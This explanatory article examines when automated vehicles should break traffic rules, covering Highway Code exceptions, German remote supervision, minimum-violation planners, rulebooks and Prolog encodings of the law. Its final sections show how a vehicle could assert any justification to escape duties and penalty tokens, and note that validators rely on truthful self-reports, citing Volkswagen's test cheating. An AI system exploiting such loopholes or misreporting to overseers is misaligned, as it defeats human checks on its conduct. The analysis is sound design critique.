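# When automated vehicles should break traffic rules, and why the decision is hard to make and to verify

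## Traffic rules, exceptions and driving software

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under set conditions. Traffic law applies to vehicles driven by an ADS, and obeying it causes no difficulty on most journeys. Occasionally, though, obeying a rule is dangerous, blocks the road or conflicts with another rule. The software then has to decide whether a departure, meaning an action contrary to the wording of a traffic rule, would be better.

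A van has stalled on a two-way road and blocks its lane. A solid centre line forbids passing, but the oncoming lane looks empty. Most human drivers would slow down, look and go round the van. Whether that is illegal depends on the jurisdiction.

The Highway Code is the official guide to road law and good driving for England, Scotland and Wales. Rule 129, in its section *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, forbids drivers to cross double white lines when the nearer line is solid. But the same rule lets them cross if necessary, "provided the road is clear", to pass a stationary vehicle. This permission is an explicit exception, meaning a condition written into the law under which an otherwise binding rule does not apply.

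In a country whose law contains the prohibition but no such permission, going around the van breaks the rule, and nothing written excuses it. There may still be good reason to do it, for example because cars are stopping behind the van just past a blind bend. A justified departure is one that no written exception covers but that there is good reason to make. The vehicle's sensors would record the same van, line and empty lane in both countries, because only the law differs.

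Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise separate hard constraints, explicit exceptions and reasons for violating a rule, and they hold that no list of exceptions can be exhaustive. The exceptions in Rule 129, for example, cover stationary vehicles, as well as pedal cycles, horses and road maintenance vehicles moving at 10 mph or less, but not a farm tractor at walking pace. Their examples of a sensible breach are mounting the pavement and moving past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle. Mounting the pavement is hard to classify, however, because Rule 145 allows driving on a pavement "in the case of an emergency", so a British driver who does so for an ambulance may have an explicit exception to rely on.

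A human driver who breaks a rule for good reason can explain it afterwards. In their survey of research on lawful driving software, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) point to the doctrine of necessity, a legal defence that justifies a breach committed to prevent greater harm. A court has time and hindsight when it considers that defence, whereas an ADS must decide whether a breach is justified before it makes the manoeuvre.

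### "MUST" and "should"

Rules also differ in how strongly they bind. According to the Highway Code's *Introduction*, a rule worded with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" is a legal requirement, and breaking it is a criminal offence. Penalties range from fines and penalty points to disqualification and, in the most serious cases, prison. The Code cites the legislation behind each such rule. Rules worded with "should", or with a plain "do not", are advice. Ignoring them does not by itself lead to prosecution, but a court may consider the lapse as evidence when deciding who is liable.

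Similar road markings can be either legally binding or advisory. Rule 130 of the Highway Code covers areas of white diagonal stripes or chevrons that separate streams of traffic. If a broken line borders the area, drivers should not enter it unless they need to and can see that it is safe. If the area has chevrons and a solid border, they MUST NOT enter it except in an emergency. If driving software misclassifies a solid border in a camera image as a worn, broken one, it will treat a criminal prohibition as advice and apply the wrong exception.

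A single binding rule can also impose different kinds of duties. Under *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* (2016), the legislation behind the Code's stop-sign rule, every vehicle must stop before the line at a junction with a stop sign. It must then not cross the line in a way likely to endanger anyone, or to make another driver change speed or course to avoid an accident. Measurement can establish whether the vehicle stopped, but whether it was likely to endanger someone depends on who else was there and what they were about to do.

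### From sensors to a path

A driver using assisted driving features such as lane keeping stays responsible throughout. But while a vehicle that the British government lists as self-driving is driving itself in a valid situation, the person inside is not responsible for how it drives and may look away from the road. The software therefore has to decide what to do at the white line, and it usually does this in stages.

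Perception software first turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as a stationary van, a solid line and an oncoming lane with nothing detected in it. A bend, a crest or the van itself can still hide a car in that lane.

Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, such as whether the van will move off or a car could come round the bend. Manas and colleagues note that many traditional prediction models rely on the implicit assumption that other people drive lawfully. This assumption keeps the range of possible futures manageable, but it fails when someone comes round the bend well above the speed limit.

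The planner, a part of the software, then chooses what the vehicle does, often in two steps. It selects a manoeuvre, such as "wait" or "change lane to the left", and then computes a trajectory, which is a path together with its timing. Engineers can apply traffic law at either step. They can write a rule as a hard limit that no trajectory may break, or as a penalty that discourages breaking it without ruling it out, and some planners rank the rules by priority. Engineers can also filter the manoeuvres before the planner selects one. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Han and colleagues that looks up the regulations relevant to a scene and removes the manoeuvres that would violate them, so that a detected no-passing zone disables lane changes for overtaking. If such a filter had no built-in exception, a vehicle behind the stalled van could only wait.

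At this point the vehicle may request help from a person. In remote assistance, staff at a distance respond to the vehicle's requests without driving it. Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet's official online text, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, with amendments up to May 2026) sets out one such arrangement for a driverless vehicle that could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law. The vehicle must stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights (a minimal-risk state). It must also propose manoeuvres that would let it continue and send data about the scene to its "technical supervision", a person who need not watch the trip continuously. That person must approve a proposed manoeuvre if the data are sufficient to judge it and it does not endanger traffic. The vehicle then carries out the manoeuvre itself.

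If no exception covers the van, the German software may plan a way around it but may not proceed without the supervisor's approval. This design is cautious, but it has drawbacks. The vehicle must stop first every time. If the radio link fails, it must again enter the minimal-risk state. The supervisor also relies on what the vehicle sends, and so may miss a motorcycle that the sensors missed.

### Deriving and applying

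Deriving means turning the legal text into rules a machine can use, which someone has to do long before the vehicle meets the van. Applying means deciding what those rules require in a particular scene. Manas and colleagues review the research on formalising traffic law separately from the research on compliance in planning. This separation is useful because either task can go wrong even when the other is done perfectly.

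Even a short traffic rule takes considerable work to turn into software. Rule 165, in the Highway Code's *Using the road*, bans overtaking across a solid line but adds "but see Rule 129". Encoding Rule 165 alone would omit the exception. Rule 129's words "stationary", "necessary" and "clear" also need tests that a computer can run. Suppose that passing a stationary van means driving 30 metres in the oncoming lane at 20 km/h. That takes 5.4 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 60 km/h covers 90 metres, so the lane must be free for at least 120 metres when the vehicle pulls out. If the oncoming car is doing 80 km/h, the lane must be free for 150 metres. Rule 129 includes neither distance, nor a speed to assume for an oncoming car that is not yet visible.

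Lawyers call such terms open-textured, meaning they have no sharp limits. German law requires a "sufficient" distance from the vehicle in front. Maierhofer and colleagues, whose work is covered in the survey by Manas and colleagues, defined this distance using advice from legal experts, court interpretations and the German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. Their definition is usable, but a court could in principle prefer another interpretation.

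Derived rules also go out of date. The Highway Code's *Updates* include a September 2023 change, made after the national speed limit for built-up areas in Wales fell from 30 to 20 mph. Software that still used the old limit would have kept treating 30 mph as legal.

Even with a perfect encoding of Rule 129, a vehicle applying it must still determine whether the van has broken down or only paused, and whether those 120 metres of lane are free or only look free. Sartor and Wyner, who write parts of the Highway Code as logic, set this problem aside by assuming that the vehicle can trust the output of its sensors. That assumption is reasonable for studying legal reasoning by itself, but on the road, sensor output isn't guaranteed to be correct.

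### Two kinds of error

A vehicle makes an unjustified departure when it breaks a rule it should have obeyed. For example, an ADS might cross a solid line to get round a stationary van that is the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. Unjustified compliance means obeying a rule, or waiting, when a departure would have been better. A vehicle might stay where it is at a red light with an ambulance stuck behind it, even though the junction is clear and rolling two metres forward would let the ambulance through.

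Unjustified compliance is easy to overlook because the vehicle has usually broken no rule, but it still does harm. Manas and colleagues warn that vehicles that follow rules too strictly may disrupt traffic and that aggressive drivers may exploit them. Excessive caution can even be unlawful. The German road traffic regulations, published on Gesetze im Internet, forbid driving so slowly without good reason that the vehicle impedes traffic.

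If the software knew all the facts, and if everyone agreed on which departures are justified, it could in principle avoid both errors. In practice it has estimates. Let p be the probability that passing the van is right, D the harm of passing wrongly, and W the harm of waiting needlessly. Passing then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × D, and waiting has an expected harm of p × W. Passing is the better choice only when

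p > D / (D + W).

If the designers count a head-on collision as 999 times as bad as a needless wait, the vehicle should pass only when it is at least 99.9% sure that passing is safe, a threshold of 0.999. A vehicle that is 99% sure will therefore wait, and if its estimates are accurate, 99 out of every 100 such waits will be needless. With a threshold of 0.98, it would pass all 100 times, avoiding the 99 needless waits but pulling out once when it should have waited. As long as the evidence stays the same, moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

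Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. The vehicle might edge forward for a clearer view, wait to see whether the van moves, or send the scene to remote staff. All of these take time, and if passing was justified from the start, the delay is itself a small amount of unjustified compliance. The Highway Code's advice on overtaking large vehicles is "If in doubt do not overtake", so a driver in doubt should wait. That is sensible for a human driver who is seldom in doubt, but a vehicle whose software is often uncertain would wait behind many vans.

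Deciding when an automated vehicle should break a traffic rule, and verifying that decision, involves four difficulties. The first is context, because rules written in advance must capture the circumstances that justify a violation. The second is uncertainty, because the vehicle cannot establish some facts in time. The third is competing safety goals, because an action that protects one person can put another at risk. The fourth is verification, which means showing, before a vehicle drives or after it has acted, that its software makes the right choice.

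## How planners that rank rules pass a broken-down vehicle

An automated vehicle behind a stalled van cannot both stay in its lane and continue its trip. Engineers can settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the requirements. The planner then looks for the trajectory that breaks them least, given their priorities, which is called minimum-violation planning. Unlike a written exception such as the one in Rule 129, a ranking applies even in situations nobody thought to list, although the order may not be sensible in all of them.

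*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) explains its planner with the example of a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The planner's three requirements are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane, in descending order of importance. Progress outranks lane keeping, so the car may cross the lane boundary to get past. The paper compares five trajectories and scores how much each one violates each requirement, with 0 meaning no violation.

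| Trajectory | Collision (0 to 1) | Lack of progress (0 to 6) | Leaving the lane (0 to 3) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass, but end outside the lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass and get furthest ahead, but end outside the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and stop | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in the lane and hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

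Hitting the vehicle ranks last because it is the only trajectory with a collision, and its perfect lane keeping cannot make up for that. Stopping ranks second to last because it makes far less progress than any of the passes. The three passes tie on progress, so the planner ranks them by lane keeping, and the car passes and returns to its lane.

### Measuring a violation

Halder and colleagues write the requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. The STL operator "globally" means a condition must hold at every moment of the trajectory, and the operator "eventually" means it must hold at least once. The car must globally avoid collisions, eventually make progress, and globally stay between the left and right boundaries of its lane.

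STL also provides a number, called robustness, for how well a trajectory meets a requirement. For lane keeping, the standard version takes the car's smallest margin to either boundary at any moment. If the car starts 0.5 metres inside the line and at its worst moment is 0.8 metres over it, its robustness is −0.8. The planner turns this into a cost:

cost = −min(0, robustness).

The penalty here is 0.8. A car that stays inside the line has a penalty of 0, so leaving more room than required does not reduce it further.

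The standard measure records only the worst moment of a violation, so it gives the same score to a car that passes and returns as to one that goes equally far over the line and stays there. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts, as a share of the planning period. Suppose a car drives 0.8 metres over the line throughout its pass, and the weight on time is 2. If it spends 40% of the planning period there, the cost is 0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6. If it spends 70% there, the cost is 2.2. The planner keeps the car close to the line when the weight on time is low and brings it back sooner when the weight is high.

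The way a planner measures violations can change the manoeuvre it chooses as well as the score. In a simulated junction where the car had to make way for an ambulance, a version of the planner that measured only how long violations lasted drove the car off the road and did not return it to its lane.

### From a ranking to one number

The table ranks the trajectories lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. Trajectories are compared on the most important requirement first, and a less important one is used only to break a tie. With exact measurements, ties are rare. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where lower is better. A strict order selects the first because it is better by 0.001 on the more important requirement, even though it is worse by 98 on the other.

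They deal with this by sorting costs into numbered bands and comparing only the band numbers. For example, the difference between exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h may not matter in practice, but exceeding it by 10 km/h is more serious. Band 0 is reserved for full compliance, so even a tiny violation falls in band 1 or higher.

Banding can change which pass the planner chooses. If the planner compared exact costs in strict order, it would choose the pass that gets furthest ahead, which has the lowest progress cost, over one that gets slightly less far but strays less from the lane. In one worked example, both passes fall into a single band covering progress costs from 5 to 7, so the planner compares them on lane keeping and chooses the one that strays less.

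Once every cost is a small whole number, the planner can pack all of them into a single score. Lane costs run from 0 to 3, which takes two binary digits. Progress costs run from 0 to 6 and take three digits, and a collision takes one. Halder and colleagues write the digits side by side with the most important requirement on the left, a technique called bit-shifting. For the three requirements this amounts to

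score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

Passing and returning scores 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, and hitting the vehicle scores 32 + 16 + 0 = 48. The lane term is at most 3, so it cannot outweigh a single step of progress, which counts for 4. Progress and lane together can reach only 27, less than the 32 for a collision. The score therefore always gives the same order as comparing the band numbers one requirement at a time. This would not work with exact values instead of bands, because in general no single number can represent a lexicographic order over continuous quantities.

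### Ranking or weighting

The score is a weighted sum, with weights of 32, 4 and 1, but it behaves like a ranking because each term is capped. In an ordinary weighted sum, engineers choose weights to reflect how much each requirement matters, and enough minor violations can outweigh a major one.

Suppose an engineer gives progress a weight of 1 and lane keeping a weight of 3. Passing the broken-down vehicle then has a total penalty of 4, made up of 1 for lost progress and 3 for leaving the lane. Stopping has a penalty of 5, so the car passes. If a row of stationary lorries replaces the vehicle, the best pass takes longer and its lane penalty rises to 2 before weighting. Passing now has a total penalty of 1 + 6 = 7, while stopping still has a penalty of 5, so the car waits. To make it pass the lorries, the engineer would have to lower the weight on lane keeping, which would make the car leave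 its lane more readily in every other scene. If progress is instead ranked above lane keeping, the car passes in both cases.

This dependence on the scene is one reason Halder and colleagues avoid weights. Another is that a weighted sum can miss sensible compromises. Take three trajectories with penalties of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two requirements. With equal weights, the compromise (6, 6) adds up to 12 and each of the others to 10. Making the weights unequal only lowers the total for one of the extremes, so no choice of weights selects the compromise.

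A strict ranking does not select (6, 6) either, since (0, 10) is best on the more important requirement. Banding can help. If the planner rounds values for the more important requirement down to bands of width 7, then 0 and 6 tie, and (6, 6) wins on the other requirement. The choice therefore depends on how wide the bands are.

### How wide a band should be

The example below uses illustrative numbers and grades collision risk. Halder and colleagues score a collision only as yes or no, though they note that other divisions are possible.

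Suppose an automated car is stopped behind a broken-down vehicle. If it waits for the next few seconds, the risk of a collision, perhaps from behind, is 1 in a million. If it passes, the risk is 3 in a million. A planner that ranks safety strictly above everything else will choose to wait. A few seconds later, it will make the same comparison and wait again. As long as the risks stay the same, the car will never pass, even if the road ahead is empty and passing would take five seconds.

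Now let the planner round risks down to bands of 10 in a million. Both risks fall into band 0 and tie, so progress decides and the car passes. If a parked lorry obstructs the view and raises the risk of passing to 12 in a million, passing moves to band 1 while waiting remains in band 0, and the car waits. (The bands of Halder and colleagues reserve 0 for full compliance. That would put 1 and 3 in band 1 and 12 in band 2, with the same outcome.)

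This behaviour depends on the width of 10. With bands of 2 in a million, waiting is in band 0 and a pass with a clear view is in band 1, so the car again waits forever. With bands of 20 in a million, even a pass with an obstructed view ties with waiting, so the car pulls out. At a width of 10, the planner may accept up to almost 10 extra collisions per million decisions in order to make progress. An engineer who ranks safety first therefore still has to decide how much risk a pass is worth, and does so by setting the width.

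Bands are also a crude way to express that decision. The planner passes at a risk of 9.9 in a million but not at 10.1, although no sensor could reliably distinguish the two. When two options tie on safety, the planner picks the one that makes more progress, whether passing saves two seconds or twenty minutes.

Waiting indefinitely may also be riskier than passing. If the risk of 1 in a million applies to three seconds of waiting, half a minute of waiting carries a risk of about 10 in a million, which is more than the risk of passing at the start. A planner that compares risks only over the next three seconds does not account for this accumulated risk.

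Halder and colleagues studied bands for a different purpose, to test how closely the banded result matches the exact lexicographic one. They generated 10,000 small artificial problems, each with eight conflicting requirements, and varied the total number of bands from 8 to 160. With more bands, the planner caused less violation beyond what the exact order required. The results show that the method can approximate a strict order well, but not that finer bands improve driving, because a close enough approximation also brings back the sensitivity to tiny differences that the bands were meant to remove.

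### Computing time and limits

The planner generates random variations of steering and acceleration, simulates where each would take the car, scores the results and shifts the next round of variations towards the better ones. It runs 20 rounds, with 1,000 variations in the first and 100 in the last.

The usual way to solve a lexicographic problem is to optimise the requirements one at a time, from most to least important, holding each result fixed before moving to the next. Halder and colleagues compared this sequential method with their single score, using 12 requirements and 1,750 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. Optimising the single score took 0.38 seconds on average, while the sequential method took 4.9 seconds. The sequential method also found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, because it must discard every sample that fails to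 match the earlier results. When it did find a solution, the two methods produced trajectories of almost the same quality.

Computing a plan took 0.38 seconds on the workstation processor used for the tests, nearly twice the 0.2 seconds for which the simulated car followed each plan before it needed a new one. The software would have to run faster, or plan less often, to control a real car in this way.

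The search can also miss the best trajectory, because a finite number of samples does not guarantee finding it, as Halder and colleagues acknowledge. Their method did at least as well as five other search methods in 74.2% to 93.1% of the scenarios, depending on the competitor. In about a quarter of the scenarios, the strongest competitor found a trajectory that broke the rules less. A planner may therefore cross a solid line because its search missed a lawful way around the broken-down vehicle.

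The planner also plans only three seconds ahead. Passing the van at 20 km/h took 5.4 seconds in the earlier calculation, so a three-second plan would end with the car still in the oncoming lane. The planner assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity. At the simulated junction, a driver who had seemed to be waiting cut in front of the car, which had to brake hard. All the tests took place in simulation, and Halder and colleagues name real-world testing as future work. For most of the requirements, engineers must still set by hand the range of costs that the bands cover.

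In this design, a normal planner first looks for a trajectory that meets every requirement, and a repair step may try to fix one that does not. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if no such trajectory is found. Because it breaks rules deliberately, a human safety operator or an automated checker should approve its trajectory. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This resembles the German arrangement, in which a technical supervisor must approve a manoeuvre that breaks traffic law.

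The CommonRoad tests rank 12 requirements. Making way for an ambulance ranks third and staying in the lane sixth, so the car leaves its lane to let an ambulance through. Keeping up with the traffic flow ranks tenth and does not apply when a slow vehicle is ahead in the same lane. Keeping to the schedule ranks last. A car following this order would stay behind a broken-down vehicle, because only the schedule favours passing and lane keeping outranks it. The five-trajectory example in the same paper ranks progress above lane keeping, so the car passes the van. The same software can use either order.

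### Rulebooks and unranked rules

Minimum-violation planning goes back to at least 2013, when Tumova, Frazzoli and others published several papers on it. In 2019, Censi, Slutsky, Frazzoli and colleagues applied the idea to traffic rules in general in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, and used the method in its vehicles.

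A rulebook is a set of driving rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns a number to an outcome, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. Censi and colleagues advise writing every rule with its violation in mind. If a speed rule gives 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, a car that must exceed the limit gets the same score however long it speeds. A rule that counts the seconds spent above 45 km/h gives a shorter violation a lower score. When every available outcome is bad, the car still has to take the least bad one, so Censi and colleagues don't use the notion of an impossible situation.

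A total order ranks every pair of rules, but a rulebook needs only a partial order, which may leave some pairs unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less severely. This is the same as lexicographic comparison when the order is total and has no ties between rules. Under a partial order, two trajectories can be incomparable, meaning neither is at least as good as the other.

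Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car facing an obstacle. Their top rule is not to get stuck behind it, and their bottom rule is to keep the path short. The rules for staying in the lane and for keeping a minimum distance from the obstacle come between these, and neither outranks the other. The car can get stuck, squeeze past within its lane, cross the line with enough clearance, or cross it in a longer detour. Getting stuck is the worst option, and the shorter crossing is better than the detour. Squeezing past breaks the clearance rule and crossing the line breaks the lane rule, so the rulebook does not rank squeezing past above or below the shorter crossing.

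Ranking one rule above the other determines how the planner passes a stationary vehicle. In planning runs for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe research car, the planner crossed the lane line to go around the vehicle when its rulebook ranked clearance above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle when the ranking was reversed.

A regulator could set the few priorities that matter most, leave the other pairs of rules unranked, and let manufacturers decide those. But somebody must complete the order before the car drives, because the car has to act even when rules conflict. Manas and colleagues describe a formulation by Xiao and colleagues that sorts the rules into classes and ranks the classes, which makes every rule comparable with every other. Halder and colleagues also require a total order.

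### Where the ranking comes from

Few people would object to putting human safety first. Censi and colleagues consider every priority below it open to discussion. They argue that, after public debate, national or global regulation rather than engineers should settle those that concern safety and liability.

In one of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in each lane, and both move slowly towards it. The car cannot stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. If the rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, at a higher speed.

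The number of ranking decisions is another obstacle. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including rules as minor as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs. They propose sorting the rules into a dozen groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups to rank, but someone still has to decide which rules belong together.

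The ranking could also come from public opinion. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a ranking by experts with people's judgements of trajectories. The team, mostly from the driverless-car company Motional, simulated 92 traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. On a crowdworking platform, 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable drive, making 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data.

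The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mainly because it did not rank clearance on the left and clearance on the right. On the others, it agreed with the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time. When a small decision tree trained on the data filled the gaps, agreement over all pairs was 78.4%. A random forest, a machine-learning model that is harder to interpret, reached 82.3%. The median participant agreed with the overall preference 84.1% of the time, so perfect agreement was not a realistic target. On the pairs that divided participants most, the rulebook with its decision tree matched the overall preference only 57.4% of the time.

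In one pair where participants disagreed with the rulebook, a car either drove much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook favoured the close pass because it ranked the correct side of the road above clearance, but none of the 14 participants favoured it. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule when it is below a threshold learned from data. Rounding small violations down to zero would achieve this, but the bands of Halder and colleagues would not if the close pass kept entirely to the correct side, because any violation counts as worse than full compliance.

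Relying on the crowd's data alone is not safe either. In another pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The random forest and a simpler statistical model both chose hitting the pedestrian, although 29 of 34 participants preferred hitting the vehicle and the rulebook's top rule excluded the models' choice. Unlike a model trained only on examples, a ranking can guarantee that a few priorities hold in every scene.

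The study did not test whether people think a car should cross the line to pass a stalled van or wait behind it, because none of its 14 rules concerns progress. It also included no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Participants judged what was reasonable, which may differ from what is lawful.

One order of rules may not suit every scene, so Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, sort 19 rules into seven groups and let users reorder the groups by context. For an ambulance on duty, progress may outrank keeping to the correct side of the road. For a car with weakened brakes, keeping a distance becomes more important. They also mention a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above keeping to the correct side. Many people might accept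 that on an empty road but not on a busy one.

Chang and colleagues tested their rule groups on the judgements that Helou and colleagues had collected, leaving out progress and comfort because the data did not support them. A single order for all 92 scenarios matched people's judgements about 81% of the time. They then kept the most safety-critical rules at the top and let an algorithm reorder the other groups in each scenario to fit the judgements. Agreement rose to about 86%, the most any such reordering could reach on this data. This supports the view that people's priorities vary with the situation. It is weaker evidence that software could work out the right order in a new scene, because an order chosen to fit a set of judgements will tend to agree with them. Chang and colleagues call learning preferences from data a non-trivial challenge.

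*Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) uses observed driving as evidence instead of opinions about videos. It estimates how drivers combine safety and progress in different traffic situations, and trains a model to predict that balance in new ones. A planner might use such a model to predict how drivers usually behave behind a stalled van, though that behaviour is not always justified.

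In one scenario that Chang and colleagues examined, several pedestrians came close to the car. The original order of the rule groups favoured swerving to restore the distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had approached it. Reordering the groups fixed this case, but Chang and colleagues suspect that the real problem was the rule, which did not distinguish between a car approaching a pedestrian and a pedestrian approaching a car.

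A wrong order or a badly written rule does more damage in a deployed fleet, because every vehicle repeats the mistake. Waymo's incidents in closed freeway lanes and at dark traffic lights also raise the possibility of such repeated mistakes. Even small changes in a rule's wording matter. Chang and colleagues tried two versions of the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road, one requiring the whole car to be on that side and the other only its centre. Switching to the centre changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs and lowered agreement with people from 81% to 79%, although the order of the rules stayed the same.

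## Writing the UK Highway Code and its exceptions as logic

A planner that ranks rules picks the trajectory that breaks them least, whether or not the law would excuse the breach. Other researchers write the traffic code as logic, including its exceptions. Software can then work out whether a duty applies in a particular scene and record its reasoning for a police officer or a court to examine.

Sartor and Wyner do this for the Highway Code's rules on junctions. Their framework has three kinds of agent:

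- The vehicle drives, and reasons about the rules as it goes.
- Violation detectors, such as speed cameras and red-light cameras, record what a vehicle does. They have no information about its reasons.
- The validator has the role of a police officer or judge. It receives the recorded violation from the detector and an account of the scene from the vehicle, and decides whether to impose a penalty.

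Inside the vehicle, machine-learning software proposes an action and a logic component checks it. The check uses the vehicle's beliefs, intention and justification. Beliefs are facts the vehicle has perceived, such as a red traffic light. The intention is the action it is about to take, such as entering the junction. The justification is an overall goal that may give it a reason to break a rule, such as rushing a patient to hospital. If the vehicle believes the light is red, intends to enter the junction and has no justification, the logic component does not permit it to enter.

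### Rule 171 and the runtime exception

Rule 171 is the Highway Code's stop-sign rule, and it applies where a solid white line also crosses the road. Sartor and Wyner write the rule in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program converts into Prolog. Prolog is a programming language in which programs consist of facts and if-then rules. With simplified names, the rule and its exceptions look like this in Prolog:

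```
must_stop(V) :- at_junction(V), stop_sign(V), solid_line(V), \+ exception(V).
exception(V) :- emergency_vehicle(V).
exception(V) :- justification(V, J).
```

V stands for any vehicle and J for any justification. The sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "\+" means that Prolog cannot prove the statement after it. The first line of code means that a vehicle must stop if it is at a junction, it detects the sign and the line on the road, and Prolog cannot prove an exception for it.

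When an ordinary car reaches the line, Prolog finds the facts about the junction, the sign and the line, and then tries to prove an exception. It fails because the car is not an emergency vehicle and has asserted no justification, so the car must stop. If the only change is an added fact, that the car has the justification of taking a patient to hospital, the third line proves an exception. The last condition of the first line then fails, and Prolog can no longer derive the duty to stop.

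| Vehicle at the line | Asserted justification | Exception | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | None | No | Yes |
| Ambulance | None | Yes | No |
| Car | Taking a patient to hospital | Yes | No |
| Car | Late for a meeting | Yes | No |

The last two cars get the same answer because J matches any justification. The clause also grants an exception to a vehicle without naming a rule, so if other rules had the same condition, a reason to roll over a stop line would also excuse driving through a red light. In the simulation, a vehicle receives its justification when the program creates it, and the clause doesn't end the exception once the patient is in hospital. The emergency clause checks only the type of vehicle, so it also covers an ambulance returning empty to its station.

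Sartor and Wyner include the runtime clause to allow for circumstances that nobody wrote down, because no list of exceptions can be complete. They describe the clause as work in progress. An earlier implementation had it, and they are building it into the new one. The encoding also leaves out the second sentence of Rule 171, on waiting for a safe gap, so it doesn't specify when a vehicle exempted from stopping may enter the junction.

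### Penalty tokens

A second mechanism limits how often a vehicle breaks rules. Each vehicle starts with a number of tokens, much like points on a driving licence. Before a departure, the program checks that the duty exists, looks up the penalty and checks that the vehicle can afford it. It then deducts the penalty and lowers the vehicle's "behaviour", a number for how likely it is to break rules:

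new behaviour = behaviour × (1 − penalty / tokens before the deduction).

Suppose a vehicle has 12 tokens and a behaviour of 0.8, and each missed stop uses 3 tokens. Behaviour falls in proportion to the tokens, so the vehicle has 9 tokens and a behaviour of 0.6 after the first missed stop, and 6 tokens and 0.4 after the second. After the fourth, both are 0, and the vehicle has no tokens left for a fifth.

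Tokens limit how many times a vehicle can break the rules, regardless of whether each breach is justified. A vehicle could use all its tokens to save a few seconds at empty junctions and have none left when it has to move past a red light to let an ambulance through.

The code also differs from Sartor and Wyner's description of the system. They write that the vehicle loses points for each confirmed violation, but the printed program deducts points as soon as it determines that the vehicle can break the rule. The vehicle therefore loses points even if no camera records the violation or the validator would excuse it.

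The tokens do not limit use of the runtime exception. The token program first checks that the duty exists. Once the vehicle asserts a justification, Prolog can no longer derive the duty, so the check fails and the vehicle spends no tokens. If engineers combined the two pieces of code as printed, a vehicle could avoid ever spending tokens by always asserting a justification.

### Checking the justification

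Rule 171 has no force if any stated reason exempts a vehicle from it, because a vehicle on a journey always has some reason to keep moving. The justifications that Sartor and Wyner mention range from a medical emergency to being in a hurry, so something must check the justification before the exception applies.

The validator could do so afterwards, but it has the same set of rules as the vehicle. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, in which a monitor records a potential violation when a vehicle moves through a red light. The validator then checks whether the rules permit that vehicle to enter the junction. If they do, the violation is "mitigated" and carries no penalty; otherwise it is "punishable". An ambulance is excused and an ordinary car is not, which is sensible as long as the list of exceptions contains only ambulances. If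 the runtime clause were added to these rules, a car that asserted any justification would have permission to enter, and the validator would excuse it because of that assertion.

A validator therefore needs a separate test of whether the claim was true, was serious enough, and called for this particular departure. Sartor and Wyner suggest that a validator could compare the case with earlier ones, but leave that for future work.

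The validator also depends on the vehicle's account of the scene. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, similarly assume that the car reports its situation truthfully. They describe RoTRA, a program with 313 Prolog rules written from the Highway Code, which advises the car but leaves decisions to it. They acknowledge that their assumption may not hold in practice, citing Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test. Each RoTRA rule belongs to either a "standard" or an "emergency" context and applies only if the car reports that context. Most rules are standard, so a car that reports an emergency receives little of RoTRA's advice.

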